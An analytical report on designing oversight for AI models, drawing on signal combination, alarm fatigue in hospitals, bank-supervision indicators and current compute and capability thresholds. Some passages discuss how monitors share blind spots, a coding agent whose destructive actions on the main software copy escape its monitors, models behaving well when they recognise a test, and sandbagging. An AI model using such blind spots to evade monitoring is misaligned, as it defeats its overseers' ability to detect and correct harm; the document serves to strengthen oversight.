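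The choice between any-one and two-of-three depends on how common dangerous models are, which the regulator may not know. Compared with two-of-three, any-one catches about 29 more of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly flags about 3 more of every 100 sound ones. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, any-one is the better rule as long as more than about one model in 10,000 is dangerous.

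The thresholds have been fixed so far, so each rule produces a different number of false alarms, which makes the rules hard to compare. The regulator could instead adjust the thresholds until every rule wrongly flags 1% of sound models. It could also use a weighted composite, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and flags the model when the total passes a single threshold. The next table compares the three rules at the 1% false alarm rate, using the bell curves from above and equal weights in the composite.

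| Rule, with 1% of sound models flagged | Caught if all three signals respond | Caught if only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 83% | 45% |
| Two of three | 94% | 10% |
| Weighted composite | 98% | 20% |

When all three signals respond to the danger, the composite does best because three scores just below their separate thresholds can add up to a very high total. When only one signal responds, the any-one rule does best. The other two signals dilute the responding one in the composite, and the two-of-three rule detects the danger only if one of them gives a false alarm at the same time. Composites and votes therefore suit a harm that the regulator understands well enough to expect several signs of it, while strict separate triggers are safer for a harm that might produce only one.

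A composite can also hide information the regulator needs to choose a response. A model that scores 4 on one test and 1 on two others has the same total as one that scores 2 on all three, but the first may need a specific safeguard and the second a general review. One broken signal can also move an average by any amount. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the median of the signals stays reliable as long as fewer than half are faulty. With normally distributed errors, though, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the average's, so detection takes correspondingly longer.

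Averaging over people can hide problems too. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulated 240 users in loosely connected online communities, with a regulator that punished users when an imperfect classifier labeled their content dangerous. The total value users produced stayed between 2.211 and 2.216 whether the classifier was perfect or made many errors. A separate measure combined the errors that affected the few users who link the communities with the cost of enforcement. It rose from 0.039 with a perfect classifier to 0.088 with one that gave many false alarms.

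Itkin designed this measure to give linking users extra weight, so its rise does not by itself show that errors involving those users do more harm. A further experiment tested this directly and found that dangerous content from linking users spread no further than other dangerous content when users influenced only their immediate neighbours. It had much larger effects in some conditions where influence could pass along a chain of users. The simulation does not represent any real platform, but it gives regulators a reason to check where errors occur before trusting a good average.

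### Signals that fail together

All of these figures assume that the signals fail independently. Suppose instead that every signal misses the same 20% of dangerous models, perhaps because they all test short answers and the danger appears only during long tasks. This is a shared blind spot. Each signal still catches 60% of dangerous models overall, so it catches 75% of those outside the blind spot. Under the any-one rule, *n* signals catch

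0.8 × (1 − 0.25ⁿ).

The catch rate is 75% with two signals, 78.8% with three and 79.7% with four. Adding more of these signals can't raise it above 80%, whereas three independent signals would catch 93.6%. The fourth signal raises the catch rate by less than one percentage point and the false alarm rate by about one point.

Suppose the regulator adds a different kind of signal, which catches half of the cases in the blind spot and nothing else. It raises the plan's total from 78.8% to 88.8%, ten times the gain from another signal of the old kind, even though it would look poor on its own because it catches only 10% of dangerous models.

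The regulator should choose signals that fail for different reasons, and judge a new signal by which cases it catches that the existing ones miss. A plan that already has three written tests of biological knowledge would probably gain more from laboratories' reports of suspicious requests than from a fourth written test.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of the 80% ceiling. If a violation changes nothing that the monitors measure, then adding more monitors of the same kind, checking more often or reducing noise in the readings won't reveal it. They describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations, such as deletions, but don't record what the agent is operating on. If the agent performs the same number of operations on the main version of the software instead of a scratch copy, every reading stays the same. A single monitor that records the target of each operation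 would reveal the change.

They treat shared noise as a separate problem. Monitors with shared noise do respond to the violation, but the same errors affect all of them. If each reading has a variance of σ² and any two readings have errors with correlation *r*, the variance of the average of *N* readings is

σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

The second term shrinks as the overseer adds monitors, but the first does not. With a correlation of 0.2, an average of 200 signals is about as noisy as an average of 5 independent ones. Detection is still possible, but it's slower than it would be with the same number of independent monitors. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a fifth monitor adds almost nothing because it reads the same audit log as the other four, so a fault in the log affects all five. Checking at different times doesn't help if the fault is always there.

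These results come from a simplified mathematical model with illustrative parameters, and the paper's simulations check the formulas, not any deployed system. The results are good evidence about the form of the problem but provide no evidence of how large *r* is for real AI monitors.

Correlation also affects false alarms. If all 200 signals fire together in response to the same harmless software update, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than 86.6%. But correlation makes voting less reliable, because two signals firing together are strong evidence only if they fired for separate causes. Suppose half of each signal's false alarms come from a cause that sets off all three signals at once. The false-alarm rate under the two-of-three rule then rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%.

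If a harm has already happened, the regulator can check which signals missed the same cases, but otherwise it has to reason from how the signals work. It can list each signal's data source and main assumption, then look for a single fault that would make several signals miss the harm. For example, two tests run by different companies may both miss it if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

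### How many alarms people can check

Someone has to investigate each alarm, so a monitoring plan can fail because it produces too many. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, found that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control panel's graphics did not give operators the overview of the process they needed, and staff kept trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control system also showed an important valve as open when it was shut, and removing alarms would not have corrected that reading.

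Hospitals have measured alarm load more closely. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco medical center for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

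Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. Many of the true alarms required no action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Smaller studies found similar proportions. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a study of 2,942 alarms, of which 8% were true and clinically significant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes another, in which 119 of 2,176 alarms (5.5%) led to a change in treatment.

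Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded, but they describe a patient's death in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to frequent alarms, contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reviews research that also found nurses ignoring alarms or inappropriately turning them off. An overseer of AI models would get far fewer alarms than a nurse, but might need days to investigate each one, so the hospital numbers don't carry over directly.

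The number of signals worth having depends partly on how many alarms an overseer can investigate. Suppose an overseer checks 50 models and can investigate 25 alarms each week. Each signal tracks a different danger, catches 60% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Real dangers are rare, so nearly all alarms are false.

| Signals | False alarms per week | Share investigated | Chance of acting on each danger tracked |
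|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 50 | 25 | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 25% | 15% |

Going from 5 signals to 50 clearly helps, because staff had time to spare. Going from 50 to 200 gains nothing if the dangers are equally likely, since a 15% chance of catching each of 200 dangers catches as many on average as a 60% chance for each of 50. If the extra signals are less accurate than the first 50, or if constant alarms make staff less careful, the overseer catches fewer dangers than it did with 50 signals.

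Signals can differ greatly in accuracy. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, the share of alarms that were true in the San Francisco data ranged from 3.3% for one kind of slow heart rhythm to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, which demands immediate attention. An overseer whose signals varied this much could free most of its staff's time by changing how it handles the few least accurate ones.

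### What automated triage changes

In the table, we assume that staff pick alarms at random, but software could filter them first. Suppose the filter discards 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones. With 200 signals, staff would then receive about 10 false alarms a week instead of 100 and could investigate every alarm that remains. The chance of acting on each danger would rise from 15% to 57%. With a filter this good, staff time would no longer be much of an objection to fine-grained monitoring.

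Triage works because an overseer can collect many signals without turning each into an alarm. Drew and colleagues found that some false alarms occurred because the heart's electrical signal was weak in some of the seven available ECG leads (separate electrical views of the heart) but not in all. They recommend that monitors use every available lead, so more data would produce fewer alarms. They also suggest that alarms for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can last for days, sound only when it starts and stops.

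Some signals also don't need an immediate response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone can stop or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, where people look for patterns across many outputs and may retrain or redesign the system. A slow decline in accuracy belongs in a periodic review and would only distract someone whose job is to stop harmful outputs as they occur. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Filtering alarms can contribute to this if staff have to answer for alarms they never saw.

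Triage does nothing about harms that no signal picks up, and it adds misses of its own. For example, if electrical noise on the ECG persists, the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied suspend all detection of abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. They sound a warning, but the patient goes unprotected until someone fixes the problem. A filter for AI alarms could fail in a less obvious way. If it is trained on past alarms, it will learn to discard whatever resembles earlier false ones, and a new kind of danger may look more like those than like any danger on record. If the filter is itself an AI model of the same type as the models it monitors, it may share their blind spots. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as a regress, because each automated monitor can make errors and somebody has to monitor it.

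Staff can recheck a sample of the discarded alarms, but this finds the filter's mistakes slowly when real dangers are rare. If the filter wrongly discards one true alarm every ten weeks and staff recheck a tenth of what it discards, they will find a mistake about once every two years. They would learn faster by planting known cases among the alarms and counting how many the filter keeps, although they can only plant examples of dangers that somebody has already thought of.

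## Tests of few against many indicators in banking and other fields

In the calculations so far, the overseer knew how readings differ between sound and dangerous cases. In practice, someone has to estimate this from past cases, and each extra signal adds something to estimate. Researchers have compared rules that use few indicators (their usual word for signals) with rules that use many in fields where past cases exist, mostly bank supervision but also criminal courts and software development.

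### Why a crude rule can predict better

An analyst who fits a rule to past cases wants it to work on new ones. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, give the standard breakdown of the average squared error on new cases:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias comes from the form of the rule, such as leaving out an indicator that matters. Variance measures how much the fitted rule would change if the analyst had collected a different sample. Noise is variation that no rule could predict.

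Suppose the noise is 1 and an analyst can choose among three rules (the numbers are invented). The first has weights fixed in advance, so it has no variance, but its squared bias is 0.2. The second has 5 fitted weights and a squared bias of 0.1. The third has 20 fitted weights and no bias. Fitting weights by least squares, the usual method, gives a variance of roughly the noise times the number of weights, divided by the number of past cases. The table gives the resulting error on new cases.

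| Past cases | Weights fixed in advance | 5 fitted weights | 20 fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 400 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

The crudest rule predicts best with 40 past cases, and the most detailed one predicts best with 400. The analyst can't tell this from how well each rule fits the data. With 40 cases, the rule with 20 weights has an average error of 0.5 on the cases used to fit it, so it looks like the best of the three even though it predicts worst.

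Aikman and colleagues reproduce an example based on London's daily temperatures in 2000, in which analysts had to recover a smooth curve from 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve was too simple to match the true one, but it still predicted better than a degree-ten polynomial. They also cite a study of investors who split their money equally among 25 assets and ignore past returns. More complex methods outperformed this strategy only with more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data.

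When harms are rare, the small number of recorded harms usually limits how many weights an analyst can fit, even if there are many cases. Records of a thousand AI models, two of which caused disasters, would support very few fitted weights.

### Two measures of a bank's capital

Haldane and Madouros (2012) applied this argument to banks. They wanted regulators to look for rules of thumb that work as well as the one a dog uses to catch a frisbee, which is to run at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant.

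They compared two measures of a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides it by assets adjusted for risk, so a safe government bond counts for less than a business loan. The second measure uses more information but requires more calculation. According to Aikman and colleagues, a large bank once needed fewer than ten calculations to work out its capital requirement, and now needs hundreds of thousands or even millions.

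Haldane and Madouros found that, among large international banks before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio. In a broader sample of American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio added little. Their evidence for the simpler leverage ratio therefore comes mainly from large, complicated banks.

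They also tested rules that combined many indicators. The Bank of England reported that these rules predicted the crisis less well than simple measures such as the leverage ratio, and that the problem persisted "over plausible sample sizes". The disadvantage of a many-indicator rule shrinks as the sample grows, but they claim that regulators are unlikely ever to see enough bank failures to overcome it.

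Aikman and colleagues examined risk weights more closely with a simulation. They used default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011 to generate 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 periods long, and calculated how much capital three sets of rules would require against a typical portfolio of company loans. One set applied the same charge to every loan, and another used a few fixed categories. Under the most detailed set, each bank estimated default probabilities from the previous five years. Losses should have exceeded capital once in a thousand years under these detailed rules, but they did so about ten times as often. Losses never exceeded capital under the two simpler sets.

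The simpler rules also required 50% more capital, which would explain some of their success. To check this, Aikman and colleagues scaled the fixed categories down to the same average capital, and the categories still did better than the detailed rules. The detailed rules failed mostly because five calm years lowered the estimated default rates, so banks held little capital when defaults returned. Estimates based on about twenty years of data brought the failure rate down to its target. For the riskiest loans, the detailed rules failed far less often than the simpler ones but required two to three times as much capital.

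Combining detailed rules with a simple limit also worked well. When Aikman and colleagues kept each estimated default probability from falling below half its historical average, the detailed rules failed only on the riskiest loans and generally required less capital than the fixed categories. An overseer can therefore use a detailed model for ordinary variation and a crude limit for periods when the model's data are misleading.

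### A tree with four questions

Aikman and colleagues then moved from simulated loans to data on 116 real banks in 25 countries. These were nearly all the banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed and 74 had survived. Few banks formally defaulted, because governments rescued them, so the researchers had to define failure partly by the scale of the rescue.

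For each of eleven indicators, they looked for the threshold that gave the largest gap between the hit rate (the share of failed banks flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of surviving banks flagged). A random guess would give a gap of zero, and a perfect indicator would give a gap of 100 points. The table shows some of their results, converted to this scale.

| Indicator | Approximate gap |
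|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 40 points |
| Total wholesale funding (mostly borrowing from other institutions and markets) | 40 points |
| Loans divided by deposits | 34 points |
| Stock-market value divided by risk-weighted assets | 30 points |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 22 points |
| Net stable funding ratio (stable funding against the funding that the assets need) | 14 points |
| Cash and government bonds divided by total assets | 14 points |

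Simpler indicators mostly did better, but the last one in the table tied for the worst result despite being about as simple as the leverage ratio, so a simple indicator still has to measure the right thing. The thresholds were tuned to the same banks used to test the indicators, so the table overstates how well every indicator performs.

Next, they combined four of the best indicators into a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short list of questions in which every answer either settles the matter or leads to the next question. A supervisor would use it as follows:

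1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, give the bank a red flag.
2. Otherwise, if its stock-market value is below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets, give it a red flag.
3. Otherwise, if its wholesale funding is below about $177 billion, give it a green flag.
4. Otherwise, give it a green flag if its loans are below 1.4 times its deposits, and a red flag if they are not.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its readings on the second and fourth indicators looked healthy, and in a weighted composite they would have offset part of the bad one. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions, gets no green flag at the third and gets one at the fourth. The bank failed partly because of its large holdings of risky mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

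The tree flagged 82% of the failed banks and 50% of the survivors, compared with 74% and 35% for the leverage ratio alone. If these rates applied to all 116 banks, switching from the single ratio to the tree would catch about three more failures and raise about eleven more false alarms. The switch is worthwhile if missing a failing bank costs more than about three and a half times as much as investigating a sound one, which seems likely for banks of this size.

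The trees performed about as well as a statistical model. Aikman and colleagues fitted trees and a logistic regression, which weights all the indicators together, to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the other 30%. They repeated this 1,000 times. With all four indicators, the regression did better than trees built by an algorithm but slightly worse than the tree built by judgement. Without the wholesale funding indicator, the algorithm's trees tended to beat the regression. The people who designed the judgement-based tree already knew which banks had failed, so its small lead is weak evidence in its favour.

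This comparison is also narrower than one between five signals and two hundred, because both methods used the same three or four indicators. It tests whether careful weighting works better than a short list of questions, and on this evidence careful weighting is hardly better. The case for the tree is then that a supervisor can use it when some data are missing and can explain to a bank's managers exactly why the bank got a red flag.

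### Bail decisions and software defects

Scarce data can't explain every success of simple rules. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in which American judges decided whether to release the defendant before trial or set bail. The judges' legal concern was whether the defendant would return to court.

Jung and colleagues built a score from the defendant's age and number of earlier failures to appear in court. They fitted a regression, rescaled its weights to a maximum of 10 and rounded them to whole numbers. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2. One earlier failure to appear adds 6 points and two add 8. A 22-year-old with one earlier failure therefore scores 12, and a 40-year-old with two scores 10. If judges released everyone who scored below 10.5, they would release the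 40-year-old and set bail for the 22-year-old.

They compared the score with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, which used all 64 recorded features except race. The two performed almost identically. Both appeared to do better than the judges, who had released 69% of defendants. With the 10.5 cutoff, judges would release 84%, and the estimated share of all defendants who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

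The random forest had tens of thousands of cases to learn from, so it was unlikely to fit coincidences. More likely, the other features contained little useful information beyond age and past failures to appear. An overseer can learn whether this is true of other features only by recording and testing them. Jung and colleagues could also start from two features that people in the field already knew were strong predictors.

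The comparison with judges is less certain than the one with the random forest. Nobody can observe whether a defendant would have returned to court if the judge had decided differently, so Jung and colleagues had to estimate this from similar cases. If judges set bail partly because of something they noticed in the courtroom, the estimates could be too favourable to the score. The researchers tested for such hidden factors and concluded that their results held up. They also applied their method to 22 other data sets and report that simple rules often rivalled complex algorithms.

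Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, tested four-question trees on ten open-source Java projects. They fitted the trees to earlier versions of each program and used them to predict which parts of a later version would contain defects. This test is harder and more realistic than a random split because the program changes between versions. One tree first classifies any part linked to four or fewer others as free of defects, then asks about features such as how many functions a part can call.

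Four questions allow sixteen patterns of exits, so Chen and colleagues built all sixteen trees and kept the one that did best on the earlier versions. On both of their performance measures, these trees predicted defects better than the leading methods. When they used only the quarter of attributes that programmers changed most often, the trees performed about as well as before, while some of the other methods did much worse. They believe short trees suit software because its data fall into a few regions with very different properties.

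Part of the trees' advantage may come from how Chen and colleagues selected them, since a tree chosen for its score on one measure should do well on that measure. In the project versions used for testing, the share of parts with defects also ranged from 2% to 99%, and only the versions near the low end resemble cases of rare disasters.

### Objections and later tests of banks

When Haldane presented his paper in 2012, the economist Eswar Prasad found it hard to argue against simplicity but asked which simple rule a regulator should choose. A rule that would have worked in the last crisis may not suit the next one. The historical comparisons also assume that banks would have behaved the same way under a different rule, but they would have adapted to it and might have got into trouble in another way.

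In Prasad's example from China, the central bank gave commercial banks two simple instructions in 2007: limit lending and avoid new bad loans. If a bank stopped lending to a weak state enterprise, its old loans to that enterprise would soon turn bad. So banks favoured the weaker state enterprises and had little credit left for private firms.

In the debate that followed, recorded in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, a participant named McAndrews objected, asking whether collecting 7,500 pieces of information from each bank had become so cheap that regulators would be remiss to settle for 75. Cheaper data weaken the argument that detailed monitoring costs too much, and they allow an overseer to look for problems it had not expected. But they don't provide any more bank failures to learn from, so the estimation problem remains.

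Patrick Honohan and Adam Posen disagreed about whether supervisors should use their own judgement. Honohan said that supervisors who use discretion are applying a very complex set of rules that they never write down, so banks cannot game them. Posen replied that the point of simple rules is to constrain supervisors, because senior officials had chosen to be lax for fifteen years. The bail results give Posen some support, since the share of defendants released ranged from about half to more than 90% depending on the judge. Haldane conceded that he did not know exactly what a simplified set of bank rules would look like.

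A later test suggests using more than one measure. In *The more the merrier*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and the net stable funding ratio, separately and together, on pre-crisis data for 76 large banks. The combined rule flagged a bank if it fell below any one of three thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms at each hit rate.

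At hit rates below 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures together. At higher hit rates, which Buckmann and colleagues think matter most because large bank failures are so costly, the combination gave fewer false alarms and allowed looser thresholds. To catch 85% of failures, a regulator using the leverage ratio alone had to flag every bank below 5%, while one using all three measures could lower that threshold to 4.15%. The risk-weighted threshold fell further, from 9.04% to 5.52%.

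This result fits the earlier calculations for signals that respond to different dangers. The net stable funding ratio is a weak predictor on its own, but it can identify a bank that has plenty of capital but unreliable funding. The result supports using three measures rather than one, but it provides little evidence about using two hundred, because the same few failures would have to support every added threshold.

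The best single measure also depended on the region. The leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted ratio in most of the world, but worse in North America, where regulators had imposed a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis. Banks may have learned to satisfy whichever measure constrained them, although the regions differed in other ways too.

In *Measure for measure*, Saunders and Willison (2021) tested separate thresholds for large and small banks that operated mainly in the UK in 2007. The ratios predicted trouble better for large banks than for small ones, so they suggest that a set of rules that is efficient for one group may not be efficient for the other.

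These studies are only partly independent. Haldane and Madouros, Aikman and colleagues, and Buckmann and colleagues all studied large banks in the 2007–08 crisis, so many of the same banks must appear in all three. Their agreement is good evidence about that crisis but much weaker evidence about the next one.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a large Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave most of these losses out of its regulatory capital, so its capital ratios stayed above the required minimums. The leverage ratio also left out most of the losses because it uses the same measure of capital. The ratio of loans to deposits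 would have made the bank look safer, because so much of the money was in bonds.

This looks like a strong argument for watching more than the headline ratios. Most of the deposits were too large to be fully insured, so customers had a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. A supervisor who tracked uninsured deposits and unrecorded losses on bonds would have had two further warnings.

But supervisors already had many warnings. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had been slow to grasp how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and had not made the bank move quickly enough to fix the ones they did identify. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Further signals might also have gone unaddressed unless someone had committed in advance to act on them.

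### What carries over to AI

The argument from scarce data applies to AI whenever an overseer wants to fit weights or thresholds to past harms. AI models also change quickly, so old records go out of date faster than banks' financial records do. These are reasons to avoid a composite score with dozens of fitted weights, but an overseer can still collect dozens of signals without claiming to know how to weight them.

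The evidence that a particular simple rule works carries over much less well to AI oversight. Bank researchers could choose the leverage ratio, and a threshold of about 4%, because they had 42 failed banks and 74 survivors to compare. For the worst AI harms, an overseer has few or no recorded cases. It can still write a short list of triggers, but it can't estimate how often they would miss a harm. Such a rule has no variance because nobody fitted it to data, but its bias is unknown and could be very large.

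For common AI failures, however, developers have thousands of examples, including wrong answers and successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They can repeat the bail study on their own data by comparing a rule based on two or three signals with a model that uses everything they record. If the two perform equally well, developers can use the simple rule to decide when to act.

More than a third of the banks in the study by Aikman and colleagues failed. If only one AI model in a hundred were dangerous, a test as accurate as the four-question tree would flag about sixty sound models for every dangerous one it caught. Nearly all its alarms would be false, as in the earlier example with two hundred signals.

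The leverage ratio has another advantage that few AI signals share, because when a regulator makes a bank raise it by adding capital, the bank gains a larger cushion against losses of any kind, including those nobody predicted. A developer that improves a model's score on a test of biological knowledge gains no comparable protection against other dangers. The nearest equivalents in AI are responses that limit damage whatever its cause, such as releasing a model to a few users first or keeping the ability to shut it down. An overseer that can't tell which signal will give the first warning has good reason to attach such responses to its triggers.

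## The few triggers now used for frontier AI

Developers and governments have attached fixed responses to only a few AI signals. Laws mostly rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue. Companies' policies mostly rely on tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The bank researchers fitted their thresholds to past failures, but nobody could do that for these AI thresholds, so each rests on an argument about how the signal relates to harm.

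### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

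training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so this model falls 10% short. Training it on about 1.7 trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold but would probably make little difference to how dangerous it is.

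Above the line, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use it. The model in the example could therefore still face the heavier duties, but only if the Commission reviewed and designated it.

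California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same two tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train an extremely capable model and avoid the heavier duties.

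None of these compute thresholds covers the computation a model performs when people use it. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the same model can solve harder problems when it reasons for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example would use about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations on a 1,000-token answer and a thousand times as many on a million tokens of reasoning. The longer attempt could succeed where the short answer failed, but the model's training compute would be the same.

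Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements in data and methods, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A compute threshold that covers only the most capable models one year may miss equally capable ones a few years later, even if no company designs models to stay below it.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts supported several kinds of threshold but were lukewarm about those based on compute.

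| Kind of threshold | What defines it | Mean agreement that it should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do, and which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Training compute | The computation used in training | 0.28 |

Survey participants agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). They were more willing to use it to select systems for closer examination (0.68), although private-sector participants tended to oppose even this (−0.17, against 0.79 for the others). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

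The EU uses compute roughly as the experts preferred. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP leads to tests and reports, so a false alarm creates some work for the developer but doesn't keep a safe model off the market. A crude signal is easier to justify when the response is this mild.

### Perplexity as an alternative to compute

In November 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed another general signal. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *q*ᵢ at each of *n* positions, its log-perplexity is

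−(1/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ),

and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better data and methods. It may also give some warning of dangers nobody has listed. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge when the score reaches 0.68 to 0.7. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he said that OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

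For the same reason, it is hard to say where to set a limit. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and cyberattacks once the score fell below 0.8, but Pachocki says this was not clear in advance. Mint's *Explained* lists further problems that he raised himself. Letting a model reason for longer doesn't lower its perplexity, so perplexity, like training compute, doesn't reflect the gains from longer reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

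Companies also measure perplexity on different texts. Pachocki hopes they can find a common method, Mint reports. For now, OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is a serious weakness in a shared standard. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the most support (1.56) of all 98 in the survey by Schuett and colleagues.

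Under the proposal, developers would not go beyond a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies this on the grounds that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Until developers agree on a number, perplexity is a signal they can monitor, but no particular score triggers a response.

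### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links a model's abilities to safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company | Dangers with thresholds | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Safeguards planned for each danger, and published reports on the remaining risk |
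| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI systems that undermine human control | Security against theft, and a reviewed argument that release is safe |

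The lists differ even though the companies build similar models. Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led to OpenAI's most serious designation so far. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI lacked good ways to assess whether AI systems could copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, so it put these dangers in a separate research category. Requiring measurability keeps thresholds meaningful, but it leaves the least understood dangers without a trigger.

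Most of these thresholds are descriptions rather than scores. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is that a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one is that a model can replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed year matters because if Anthropic compared each new model with whatever people could already use, each might add only a little, and a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

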